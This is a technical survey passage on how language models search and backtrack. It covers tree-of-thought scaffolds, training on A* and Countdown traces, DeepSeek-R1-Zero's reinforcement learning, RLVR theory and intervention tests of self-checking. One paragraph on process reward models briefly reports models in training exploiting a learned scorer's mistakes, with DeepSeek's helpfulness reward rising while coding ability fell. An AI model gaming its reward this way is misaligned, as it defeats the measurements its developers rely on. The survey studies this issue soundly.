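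| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | \$15.72 |
| Land's solver | 72.9% | \$38.99 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, preview | 45.1% | \$77.16 |

GPT-5.2 Pro cost about eight times as much as GPT-5.2 and scored 1.3 points higher, and the Deep Think preview cost twice as much as Land's system of 29 answers and three judges. The extra cost could come from parallel samples, longer chains of thought or higher prices, and an outsider who sees only the score and the cost can't tell which. If Deep Think samples many answers and selects one, it also uses an outer loop, and its win over Land's system is little evidence about whether the model has learned to search by itself. The 54.0% entry for Gemini 3 Pro, which Land's summary treats as a standalone model, came from a refinement scaffold built by the company Poetiq.

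AlphaEvolve's continued use shows that customers value the whole system, but it doesn't show that they need its evolutionary algorithm. The best evidence for the loop itself is the ablation, which dates from 2025. Still, there is good reason to expect such a loop to last longer than Land's. A stronger model may find a good program in fewer attempts, but on an open problem nobody knows how good the best program is, and running another candidate still takes few resources and is a reliable way to find a better one.

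Scaffolding can also help without any search over candidates. Zheng and colleagues describe a problem about geometric tilings in which the AI co-mathematician turned the core of the question into a logic problem that standard software could solve. Without the scaffold, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think both tried a purely theoretical solution, which was far harder. In another problem, the AI co-mathematician looked up the exact statements of theorems in published papers, while the other two relied on more general theorems whose conditions they could not match to the problem.

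Zheng and colleagues credit the first success to stored files and the ability to develop longer programs, and the second to literature search. None of these features generates competing answers or chooses between them. Two hand-picked examples can't show how much such features add overall, but a scaffold can outperform the model inside it for reasons other than choosing between answers.

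## Search written out in the model's own text

Tree of thoughts and RAP keep the search loop in code, but a model can also write the entire search into a single text. Researchers have gotten models to do this by prompting them and by training them on recorded searches.

### Handing over decisions by prompt

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Tree-search Ability of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 a fixed system message, which is an instruction placed before the user's question. One version described breadth-first search, in which GPT-4 should write down several numbered scenarios when it couldn't be sure of the best step, and then continue each of them. The other described depth-first search, in which GPT-4 should go back when a step could not succeed, name the position it had returned to and try something else. Neither version included a solved puzzle as an example.

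When GPT-4 was given the breadth-first message and asked to make 16 from 2, 3 and 10, it listed the sum and product of each pair, which gave six first steps. It then did the same with the two numbers left after each step, and one of the twelve results was 6 + 10 = 16. Its only evaluation was recognising 16 at the end, without rating any earlier position, which is enough for a very small tree. For longer puzzles, the message set a target of about 8 lines at the third step and 16 at the fourth, but gave no instructions for choosing which possibilities to leave out.

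Zhang and colleagues tested four puzzles, including one about measuring water with two unmarked bottles. A single breadth-first reply solved 77% on average, compared with 44% for one chain of thought and 70% for tree of thoughts keeping five states. The breadth-first replies were more than three times as long as the chains. But taking the best of three chains used nearly as many tokens per puzzle as breadth-first (about 750 against 840) and solved only 63%.

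The depth-first message did much worse, averaging 46%. Replacing the message with four worked examples raised depth-first search to 80%, so GPT-4 could carry out the procedure but needed to be shown how.

*LLM-First Search* (Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu, 2025) leaves more of the work to code. At each step, the model decides in response to one prompt whether to continue from the current state or explore elsewhere. If it continues, it scores every legal action in response to a second prompt. Code then carries out the highest-scoring action and adds the others to a queue ordered by score. If the model chooses to explore, code decides where the search goes next by taking the top entry from the queue.

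| Decision | Tree of thoughts | LLM-First Search | Autonomous tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which actions to consider | Model | Code | Model |
| What an action leads to | Model | Code | Model |
| How good a candidate is | Model | Model | Model, often unwritten |
| When to leave a line | Code | Model | Model, guided by the prompt |
| Where to go next | Code | Code | Model, guided by the prompt |
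| When to stop | Code | Code | Model |

Herr and colleagues compared their method with Monte Carlo tree search on small Sudoku boards and on Countdown, which extends the Game of 24 to other targets and other quantities of numbers. These are the shares of games won:

| Task | GPT-4o, MCTS | GPT-4o, LLM-First | o3-mini, MCTS | o3-mini, LLM-First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 5 numbers | 60.0% | 63.2% | 69.5% | 70.5% |
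| Countdown, 7 numbers | 32.6% | 47.4% | 41.1% | 78.9% |
| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 100% | 96.8% | 90.5% | 96.8% |
| Sudoku, 6 × 6 | 0% | 2.2% | 4.2% | 25.3% |

Most of these figures match a whole number of wins out of 95, which would be 19 games played five times each, so the small differences mean little. The large leads are on the harder tasks with o3-mini, a reasoning model. Part of these leads may come from poor tuning of the rival method, MCTS. Herr and colleagues chose its exploration constant by testing three values with GPT-4o, then used the same value with o3-mini. Raising the constant from 0.5 to 1.0 cut GPT-4o's result on 4 × 4 Sudoku from 100% to 2%. This sensitivity supports their view that a fixed constant is fragile, but it also makes the size of the advantage uncertain.

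### Imitating A*

Prompting depends on the model already being able to follow the procedure, whereas training can teach it one. Wei and colleagues point out that developers can train a model on the good solutions that a tree search finds. Training on the solutions alone leaves out the search, and Zhang and colleagues measured the difference this makes with Llama 2 13B. The model's success rate averaged 83% across the four puzzles after training on GPT-4's breadth-first searches, and 46% after training on just the solution paths cut from those searches.

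In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) recorded the steps of A\*, a classical search algorithm, instead of those of a language model. A\* keeps a *frontier* of positions it has reached but not yet explored, and always explores the one with the lowest sum of path cost so far and estimated cost remaining. In a maze, the estimate is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls.

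Every event in the algorithm becomes a short line of text. For example, "create 0 1 c1 c2" means that the cell at coordinates (0, 1) has joined the frontier, one step from the start and an estimated two from the goal. A "close" line with the same numbers means that A* has picked that cell to explore. The text ends with the shortest path. Ordinary A* code keeps the frontier in a list, but here the frontier is the set of cells that have a "create" line and no "close" line yet. To write the next "close" line correctly, the model has to find the frontier cell whose two distances have the lowest sum, and it makes that comparison in its activations rather than in the text.

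Lehnert and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, from scratch on such traces. The models had 15 to 175 million parameters. On more than 90% of unseen mazes, those trained on a version of A* without randomness reproduced its trace without error, even though traces were often thousands of tokens long. For a trace of 3,000 tokens, a 90% success rate requires an average accuracy of about 99.996% per token. Prediction errors evidently need not accumulate when the rules are few and the training text is free of noise, although GPT-4 did far worse on ordinary text games.

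Models trained only on the shortest paths did much worse than trace-trained models when they had 100,000 training examples or fewer. With enough data, they matched the weakest of the trace-trained models. So in the maze tests, writing out the search mainly reduced the amount of training data needed, but it made outputs at least ten times as long.

The next stage taught the model to search less. Lehnert and colleagues first trained it on traces from a version of A* that broke ties at random, so that it could write several different traces for the same task. They then used code to keep each new trace that was shorter than the original and ended in an optimal plan, and trained the model again on the resulting set. They tested the final model, Searchformer, on Sokoban, in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked spots and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Searchformer found an optimal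 solution to 93.7% of unseen puzzles, with up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the A* program it had learned from. Each step takes several passes through a neural network, so fewer steps did not mean less computation than A*. The result shows that a model can learn to search in fewer steps than the procedure it copied, at least when code selects the better traces.

### Countdown, with the dead ends left in

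A* is an efficient algorithm, and its traces always reach the goal. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a model on much messier searches, many of which failed. They tested it on Countdown with four numbers, which works like the Game of 24 except that the target can be any whole number from 10 to 100.

A recorded search for 16 from 96, 11, 78 and 22 runs like this. It is a shortened form of an example in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, a later study that used almost the same format:

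1. 96 − 78 = 18, which leaves 11, 18 and 22.
2. 22 − 11 = 11, which leaves 11 and 18.
3. 18 − 11 = 7 and 18 + 11 = 29. Neither is 16.
4. Return to 11, 18 and 22. Try 18 − 11 = 7, which leaves 7 and 22.
5. 22 − 7 = 15 and 22 + 7 = 29. Neither is 16.
6. Return to 11, 18 and 22. Try 22 ÷ 11 = 2, which leaves 2 and 18.
7. 18 − 2 = 16. Goal reached.

Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 searches using 12 variants of breadth-first and depth-first search. The programs ranked positions by simple measures, such as how far the sum of the remaining numbers was from the target, and 57% of the searches reached the target. The text recorded the positions, the goal checks and the returns to earlier positions, but not the scores, so a model trained on it had to learn for itself which positions were worth exploring.

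They trained a model with 250 million parameters from scratch on these texts, and a second model of the same size on 500,000 correct solutions without search. On new sets of numbers, the first solved 51.3% of games and the second 25.7%, although the first had seen only 285,000 correct solutions. On targets absent from training, the first model still solved 49.0%.

The model also served as the world model, computing the result of each step itself instead of having code do it. It made about 2.2 arithmetic errors per search. An error need not ruin the search, since the model can still find the answer on another branch. Its choices did not closely match any one of the 12 programs. The largest overlap in positions visited was with a form of depth-first search, at 0.57 on a scale where 1 means identical.

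However, the comparison with the second model is uneven, because one model could write up to 4,096 tokens and try dozens of combinations, while the other had a single short attempt. The gap in their results therefore can't show whether written search uses computation more efficiently than sampling more answers.

### One long search or many short answers

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, tested this using equal compute. For each game, they trained two small models from scratch, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku. The *backtracking model* learned from depth-first searches, and the *direct model* learned only from the solution paths in those searches. At test time, the backtracking model wrote one long search, while the direct model produced many independent answers and succeeded if any of them was correct.

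Equal cost does not mean equal numbers of tokens. Every new token draws on all the earlier ones, so the later tokens of a long text cost more. Qin and colleagues estimate the total computation as

$$N L\left(F\,T+d\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of texts, $T$ is the length of each in tokens, $L$ is the number of layers, $F$ is the fixed cost per token in each layer and $d$ is the width of the network. For the Countdown model, one search of 4,096 tokens costs as much as about 23 answers of 256 tokens, although 16 such answers would contain the same number of tokens.

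The direct model outperformed the backtracking model on Countdown at every budget. The backtracking model did better on hard 9 × 9 Sudoku boards with about 20 cells filled in, though its lead shrank as the budget grew.

Part of the explanation is the quality of the recorded searches. The depth-first program solved only 57% of the Countdown games, and the backtracking model already solved 51%. Backtracking models did no better as they grew from 3 million to 144 million parameters, because they were copying the same limited program. The direct model did improve with size and solved most of its games within ten attempts. The program that produced the Sudoku traces solved about 97% of boards, so the models had far more to gain from imitating it.

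Better traces are hard to design by hand. A mixture of 32 search strategies raised the Countdown result but did not beat the direct model. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) proposes repairing a model's own failed searches by inserting steps from a known solution and letting the model continue from there.

Writing every step was also wasteful. When Qin and colleagues removed the last step of each line from the Countdown training text, the backtracking model solved 124 of 200 games, up from 102 and about level with the direct model. With the shorter text, the model has to work out that step in its activations, but this is a single calculation and much less than an internal search.

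The depth of the tree also matters. Countdown takes three steps, while a hard Sudoku board has about 60 empty cells. In one of Qin and colleagues' Sudoku traces, the program guesses 1, 3 and 6 for three cells in the top row and reaches a contradiction. It changes the 6 to 8 and reaches another. It then goes back to the second cell, changes the 3 to 9, and can then deduce the rest of the board. The program keeps its first guess throughout, whereas a fresh answer would have to get every guess right from the start.

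This effect can be large. Suppose a puzzle requires ten guesses, each between two equally likely options. Independent attempts would take 1,024 tries on average to get all ten right, while a search that detects each wrong guess immediately would need only about 15 guesses. The advantage depends on detecting mistakes early, which Sudoku often allows. In Countdown, a bad first step usually becomes apparent only at the end of a sequence of steps, and there are few correct steps to preserve.

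To test the role of depth, Qin and colleagues joined two Countdown games. The player had to use four numbers to make a fifth, then combine that with three more to reach the target. The direct model's lead narrowed, and at some budgets the backtracking model overtook it. They also made the Sudoku search shallower by filling in ten extra cells on each board. This reduced the backtracking model's lead, although the result was unclear for a smaller model.

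The direct model also relied on an outside check to pick out its correct answers, and many tasks have no such check. When Qin and colleagues used majority voting on Countdown instead, taking many samples worked about as well as taking one. The backtracking model writes its own goal checks and stops when it finds a solution. On tasks without a sound verifier, the comparison could therefore give a different result than it did on Countdown, but a model's own checks would also be less reliable on those tasks than a test of whether two numbers match.

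In all these studies, people supplied the search loop as a prompt, as code or as recordings of a program that could already search. The trained models show that a transformer can carry out such a loop in text, sometimes more efficiently than the program it learned from. The studies do not establish whether rewarding correct final answers alone would produce the loop. Qin and colleagues' backtracking model solved nearly 70% of Countdown games after reinforcement learning, but it had learned to backtrack from recorded searches before that training began.

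## Reinforcement learning: where backtracking and self-checking come from

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a more direct test of whether a search loop can arise from rewards alone. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the model with a reward for correct answers and no examples of search. They claim that it learned to check its work and explore alternatives.

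### Training on answers alone

Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. The prompt contained only an instruction to reason first and then answer, with each part between markers. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses. Code checked each response by comparing its final answer with a known solution or by running its program on test cases, and gave one reward for a correct result and another for using the markers.

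The update rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group. As in RLVR-World, the advantage $A_i$ measures the reward for answer $i$ against the group's average and spread. Leaving the marker reward aside, if one answer in 16 is right, it gets about +3.87 and each wrong one gets −0.26. If twelve are right, each gets only +0.58 and the wrong ones get −1.73. Training then adjusts the weights to increase

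$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Here $G$ is the group size, and $\rho_i$ is the answer's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The clipping removes the incentive to move that ratio far from 1 in a single update. The last term penalises drifting from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

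Each answer gets a single advantage for its whole text, so if a correct answer contains a dead end followed by a recovery, training makes both more likely. Backtracking can become more common this way as long as answers that contain it succeed more often than others in their group.

### Accuracy, length and the word "wait"

Over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote raised it to 86.7%. The largest gains came on hard problems. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, accuracy on the hardest of five levels rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the easiest three levels reached 90–95% early and stayed there.

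Answers also grew steadily longer, which Guo and colleagues attribute entirely to the model's own adaptation. But at least part of the growth reflects a change they made, because accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when they raised the maximum length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536.

The researchers measured reflection by counting occurrences of ten words, including "wait", "mistake", "but", "verify" and "check". The count rose five- to seven-fold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. These counts are rough evidence because "but" has many uses and longer answers contain more of most words. The spikes in "wait" also came at about the time the limit on answer length doubled.

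Their best-known example is an "aha moment" in an intermediate version of the model, which was solving

$$\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x.$$

The model squared both sides, rearranged, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. The second attempt also begins by squaring both sides, so the published passage shows the model returning to an earlier point but not switching to a different approach.

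DeepSeek-R1, the better-known model, is weaker evidence of emergence than R1-Zero because DeepSeek trained it on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did this partly because R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on tree search

Guo and colleagues had also tried Monte Carlo tree search. They split answers into steps and searched over those steps, with a trained value model as the evaluator. They then trained both the language model and the value model on the answers they found, and searched again. AlphaZero improved at chess and Go through a similar cycle.

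They describe two obstacles. Text offers far more possible continuations than chess, so they capped the number explored from each state, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also relies on a value model to guide every step, and they found it difficult to train one accurate enough to keep the cycle going.

*Process reward models*, which score each reasoning step instead of just the final answer, had other drawbacks. It is hard to define a step and to judge whether it is correct, and a model in training learns to exploit a learned scorer's mistakes. DeepSeek saw this exploitation with a different learned reward, for helpfulness, which kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. An imperfect evaluator in a scaffold carries the same dangers, but in training its errors permanently change the model's weights.

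The researchers don't rule out such methods. They accept that tree search can help a finished model when it has a good value model, and R1 itself gained from an outer loop. A single answer from R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, a majority vote solved 86.7%, and at least one of 64 answers was correct for 90.0%. But during R1-Zero's training, no outside code selected between steps. According to Hubinger and colleagues' argument, a model has the most to gain from learning the loop itself under these conditions.

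### The same training, two different models

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi (who also led the *Stream of Search* study), Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) investigated why this kind of training works on some models and not others. They trained two base models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown for 250 steps. A correct answer earned 1 point and a correct format earned 0.1. Both models started at similarly low accuracy, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

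Qwen's answers became longer and more accurate from around step 30. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviors in the text:

- *Verification* checks a result, for example against the target.
- *Backtracking* explicitly abandons an approach after detecting a problem.
- *Subgoal setting* names an intermediate result to aim for.
- *Backward chaining* works from the target towards the starting numbers.

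As Qwen improved, it verified and backtracked more, which Llama rarely did at any stage. Even before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed more of all four behaviors than either the small Llama or the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which still seldom backtracked.

This comparison alone can't show what caused the gap, because the two models differ in many other ways. Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed the starting model and repeated the same reinforcement learning. In one set of experiments, they *primed* the model by training it briefly on 1,000 example solutions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples, with instructions to use only certain behaviors. One version allowed backtracking but not verifying, setting subgoals or working backwards. Another used all four behaviors, and a variant of it kept only solutions with wrong answers. Two controls contained no reasoning. One had an empty chain,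 and the other had placeholder tokens that matched the length of the real examples.

Priming covered only Countdown, so the researchers also changed the general mathematical text that Llama learned from. Backtracking and verification were rare in a sample of 200,000 documents from two collections of such text. The researchers selected one set of documents that contained these behaviors and another that barely did, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite both sets as questions, thoughts and answers. They then trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of one set or the other.

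| What Llama trained on first | Countdown accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | About 30% |
| Empty chains or placeholder tokens | About 30–35% |
| Examples with all four behaviors | Equal to or above Qwen |
| The same behaviors, only wrong answers | Same as with correct answers |
| Mathematical text rich in the behaviors | Comparable to Qwen |
| Mathematical text with few of them | Limited improvement |

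In models primed with all four behaviors, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more common, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. Either of these last two persisted when the priming examples paired it only with backtracking. Priming could also do harm. After training on empty chains of thought, Qwen stopped exploring the behaviors it had shown before.

### How far the causal claim holds

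Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the behaviors are a causal factor in whether a model improves. Their experiments support a causal effect of the training examples, but it is less certain that the four named behaviors produce that effect.

The placeholder control rules out extra length as the explanation. But the control contains no arithmetic, and all five sets of behavior examples include backtracking, so none of the priming sets contains ordinary step-by-step attempts without backtracking. Llama might therefore have benefited partly from seeing how to write out Countdown calculations.

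The two sets of mathematical text come closer to that missing control, since both contain written reasoning in the same format and only one of them helped. But their underlying documents differ, and the rewriting model had instructions to include the behaviors in one set but no such instructions for the other. It may have made that set more detailed or exploratory in ways the four categories don't capture.

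The result with wrong answers is less surprising than it seems, because a search that ends in the wrong place can still contain valid sums, correct comparisons with the target and sensible returns to earlier numbers. Many of the recorded searches used for training in *Stream of Search* also failed to reach the target, yet the model still learned to search. The result shows that the examples need not end correctly, but it doesn't show that the quality of their reasoning is irrelevant.

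The paper also calls the behaviors necessary, which its evidence doesn't establish. Llama rarely showed them and improved little, but experiments with two small model families on one game can't rule out other ways to improve. Late in training, even Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it reached the target. Counting phrases would miss this implicit checking. In other cases it would include checks that have no effect on the answer, which can be detected only by intervening on the text.

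### New behavior, or more of the old?

Priming provides examples of the loop, and the base version of Qwen already produced some of its parts. These results suggest that reinforcement learning amplifies existing behavior. Gandhi and colleagues state that it can only amplify behaviors that appear in successful attempts.

Amplification can still change a model greatly. Suppose a model backtracks in 1% of its answers, and each round of training multiplies the odds of backtracking by 1.5 because those answers succeed more often. After twelve rounds, the model backtracks in more than half of its answers. A model that never backtracks stays at zero however long training continues.

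Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1-Zero's base model had seen a large amount of reasoning in its training text, including web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. They argue that this exposure let the model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out good ones. This account fits the view that reinforcement learning amplified strategies the model already had better than it fits their claim that the model developed its strategies autonomously.

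To test the role of copied reasoning, they trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version. Because Qwen2-Math-7B predates o1, these gains can't come from transcripts of o1's reasoning, but they could still build on human-written corrections and checks. The comparison also measures accuracy, not how often the model reflected.

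The starting model matters in other ways too. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful gains on AIME problems, and the models' answers became repetitive as they grew longer. Larger models improved, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2-Math-7B and the much smaller Qwen model that Gandhi and colleagues used also improved.

We can test the objection without counting phrases by measuring coverage, or pass@k, which is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a base model can solve a problem in one of many attempts, training may have only made an existing solution more frequent. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each problem per attempt. After training, it always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest. Going from one attempt to 64 raises the base model's score from 10% to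 99.9%, while the trained model's score stays at 80%.

Yue and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison. *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search* (Hong, Yu and Pan, 2026) reports their finding that RLVR raises average accuracy but often fails to widen coverage, and sometimes narrows it. This is serious evidence against the view that training creates new abilities, though more attempts also give a model more chances to reach the right number through bad reasoning. Someone using the base model would also need a verifier to find the one good answer among many.

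DeepSeek's comparison with repeated sampling doesn't resolve this objection. A majority vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, far below R1's. But majority voting discards rare correct answers, which pass@k counts, and R1 wasn't trained from GPT-4o.

A stronger reply is that short training runs may miss behaviors that emerge in longer ones. Gandhi and colleagues stopped after 250 steps, while R1-Zero used "wait" frequently only after 8,000. The two runs aren't directly comparable, since the models, tasks and batch sizes differ. The change in R1-Zero's length limit also makes it hard to attribute the late spikes in "wait" to training time.

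Tasks that combine several skills raise another difficulty for the objection. Suppose a problem requires two independent skills, and the base model uses each correctly 1% of the time. It solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, and a set of 64 attempts includes a success only 0.6% of the time. If training on simpler problems raises each skill to 80%, the model solves the combined problem 64% of the time. The base model already had both skills, but it would rarely combine them successfully in any practical number of attempts. Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, cite a related finding by Park and colleagues (2025), who reported that reinforcement learning on Countdown can improve performance on problems unlike those in training.

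### A proof that training can teach retreat

Wei and Kim prove a result about how such a combination can arise. They represent reasoning as finding a path through a graph. One edge leads from the start node to a fork with $W$ branches. Each branch contains $K$ *diamonds* in a row and ends in a leaf. A diamond is a pair of nodes joined by $L$ parallel edges. One leaf is the target, and the others are dead ends.

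The model is far simpler than a language model. It chooses the next edge using only the current edge and its direction, with no information about earlier steps or which leaf is the target. After pretraining, it chooses each available edge with equal probability, including the one it just crossed.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates only shortest paths to the leaves. It learns to keep going forward, but these paths contain no backward moves, so its behavior after a dead end does not change. After it backs across one diamond, it faces one edge that leads farther back and $L$ edges that lead forward, and it continues backward with probability only $1/(L+1)$. If it turns around, it follows its new training straight to the same dead end.

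In RLVR, the model generates its own paths and receives the reward

$$r=\mathbf{1}\{\text{path reaches the target}\}-\beta\,|y|,$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the path. Wei and Kim prove that it learns to keep going in whichever direction it is heading, forward on the way in and backward after a dead end. The backward moves can be slow to learn. Near the middle of a branch, the model may at first get the wrong signal, because a backward-facing position could mean either a retreat or an accidental U-turn on the way in. As the forward moves become reliable, accidental U-turns disappear and the signal corrects itself.

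Their main theorem says that the RLVR model needs time proportional to $WK$ to find the target, while the SFT model needs time proportional to $WL^K$. Their illustration has three branches, three diamonds per branch and five parallel edges per diamond. Working out the expected path lengths from the transition probabilities gives:

| Model | Expected steps to the target |
|---|---|
| Pretrained | About 440 |
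| After SFT on shortest paths | About 3,180 |
| After RLVR | 36 |

In this example, SFT makes the model much worse, because it now re-enters every dead end. The retreat that RLVR teaches is another example of existing steps combining into something practically new. The pretrained model gave every backward step some probability, but in the larger graph Wei and Kim used for their experiments, with 15 diamonds per branch and five parallel edges in each, the chance of retreating straight through a whole branch was $(5/36)^{15}$, or about one in seven trillion. RLVR makes this retreat close to certain.

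The proof covers only a limited form of backtracking. The model never judges a branch to be unpromising, because at a leaf it can only turn around. It learns only to keep retreating, and an outside verifier stops it at the target. Since every path continues until it reaches the target, the reward for success is always the same, and only the length penalty makes the total reward differ between paths. R1-Zero had no such penalty, but it did have a maximum length, which Wei and Kim expect to work similarly. The proof also uses exact average updates instead of estimates from a limited number of samples.

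Imitation can also match reinforcement learning, since a base model that imitates the RLVR model's paths, including its retreats, becomes just as efficient. DeepSeek's results fit this. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after extensive reinforcement learning, and 72.6% after imitating R1's output without any reinforcement learning of its own. Imitation fails in the proof because the examples leave out the failed attempts. In earlier studies, the same omission hurt models trained only on solution paths.

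An outer loop can also make up for most of what SFT fails to teach. If a program keeps a list of visited edges and prevents the model from crossing the same edge twice in the same direction, the SFT model's time falls from exponential in $K$ to proportional to $WKL$. The RLVR model is still faster by a factor of $L$.

### Whether training loses rare solutions

Hong and colleagues reach a less favorable conclusion about RLVR. They argue that it systematically eliminates correct solutions that the base model rarely produces. Let $\pi_k(\tau)$ be the probability of a complete reasoning text $\tau$ after $k$ updates. If the training sample misses that text, the next update changes its probability to

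$$\pi_{k+1}(\tau)=\frac{\pi_k(\tau)}{1+\alpha_k},\qquad \alpha_k=\sum_{\tau'\in S_k}\pi_k(\tau')\left[e^{R(\tau')/\beta}-1\right],$$

where $S_k$ is the set of sampled texts, $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the update. Since probabilities must add up to 1, raising the probability of the sampled correct texts lowers everything else. If those texts have a combined probability of 20% and the update doubles their weight, $\alpha_k$ is 0.2 and every other text falls to 83% of its previous probability. Ten updates of that size would leave 16%. The rarer a text becomes, the less likely training is to sample it.

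The derivation assumes that raising the probability of one text does not help any text outside the sample. In Wei and Kim's proof, by contrast, the model learns individual moves, so improving one move helps every path that uses it, including paths the model has never tried. Real networks share weights across all their outputs, so learning to check a sum can also help with other problems. Which theory is the better guide depends largely on how much learning carries over in this way, and neither proof establishes how much does.

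Hong and colleagues tested their prediction on MATH-500 with Qwen-2.5-7B. They sampled 64 answers per problem, trained on this fixed pool for 300 steps and tracked the probability of particular correct answers. The two most likely correct answers to each problem became about 1.6 times as likely, while the two least likely fell to about 0.3 times their original probability. For problems with at most two correct samples, the correct answers fell to about 0.4 times their original probability.

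The last result is hard to explain with their formula. If every sampled answer to a problem is wrong and wrong answers get zero reward, $\alpha_k$ is zero and the rare correct answer loses no probability. With so few correct answers, there is also almost no competition between them. The decline more likely comes from updates on other problems, which the derivation excludes.

A model can also become less likely to write one exact text without losing the method, because it may now write the same solution in different words. If the probability of a 500-token answer falls to 0.3 times its original value, each token has become only about 0.2% less likely on average.

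Hong and colleagues instead leave the proposer unchanged and train a separate verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. The verifier learns to give each partial solution a value equal to the sum of the values of its observed continuations. A correct ending is worth 10 and a wrong one 0.1, so a single success outweighs many failures. Although they call the system Amortized Reasoning Tree Search (ARTS), in the main test it only picks the best of 16 finished answers.

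ARTS reached 74.6%, while a single answer from the same base model trained with GRPO reached 74.7%. A conventional step-scoring verifier reached 73.8%. The base model with 16 samples and no trained verifier reached 73.9%, though it is unclear how the answer was chosen from those samples. The new verifier's overall benefit is therefore small or uncertain.

The case for ARTS depends more on the problems that the GRPO model failed in all 16 attempts. On these, ARTS picked a correct answer 6.9% of the time, compared with 1.7% for each of the two conventional verifiers and 2.7% for a random choice. These percentages fit a set of 58 problems, of which ARTS solved four and each conventional verifier solved one, so its lead could easily be luck.

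Selecting problems because the trained model failed them also means the base model can't do worse on them. If the set contained 58 problems, the GRPO model solved 442 of the 500 within 16 attempts. The base model solved 443, based on its reported coverage of 88.6%. By the same arithmetic, the trained model failed about eleven problems that the base model solved, and solved about ten that the base model failed. That would be evidence that RLVR changes which problems a model can solve, but not that it reduced coverage at 16 samples.

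## Interventions: whether the checking decides the answer

Reinforcement learning can make a model write more sentences that look like checks. But in the Game of 24 example, a model that calls 10, 13 and 13 hopeless might have switched to 13 − 9 without that verdict. To find out whether the verdict affects the choice, a researcher has to change the verdict and see whether the model still switches.

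### Three conditions for a working loop

A model runs a selection loop of its own if its text or activations meet three conditions:

- *Alternatives:* they represent at least two candidates that the model could pursue.
- *Evaluation:* they contain something that distinguishes better candidates from worse ones.
- *Control:* changing that evaluation changes which candidate the model pursues.

Suppose a researcher changes "hopeless" to "promising" in the example and samples 100 continuations of each version. If 90 continuations switch to 13 − 9 after "hopeless" but only 20 do after "promising", the written verdict controls the choice. If 90 switch in both cases, the verdict doesn't control it, although the activations may contain a judgment that the edit didn't change.

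Words such as "wait" meet none of these conditions by themselves. "Wait" doesn't name or rate an alternative, and the model may continue in the same direction after writing it, as R1-Zero does in its "aha moment".

Researchers mostly intervene on activations through *ablation*, which switches off part of the network, or *steering*, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the model generates text. Almost any disturbance changes a network's output, so they also need controls, such as switching off randomly chosen parts.

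### What checking does after the first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of maths problems. Another language model marked every line where a response reached a possible final answer, and human readers accepted 94% of a sample of these marks. Kang and colleagues call the text between two such answers a reflection.

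More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models under 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

These counts make checking look somewhat worse than it is, because a good check should not change a right answer. If 75% of first answers are right, a gain of 3.5 points means reflection fixes a net 14% of the wrong ones, and a gain of 1.4 points means about 6%. Reflection is also counted only after the first answer, so the counts miss much of a search, such as three approaches that a model abandons before it reaches any answer.

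Kang and colleagues cut correct responses short after each answer from the first to the sixth, and trained two ordinary models on each version, using equal amounts of text. Models trained on responses with six answers were about 4 points more accurate than those trained on responses with one. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers and only 0.3 points from later corrections, so the examples of rechecking barely taught the models to correct mistakes.

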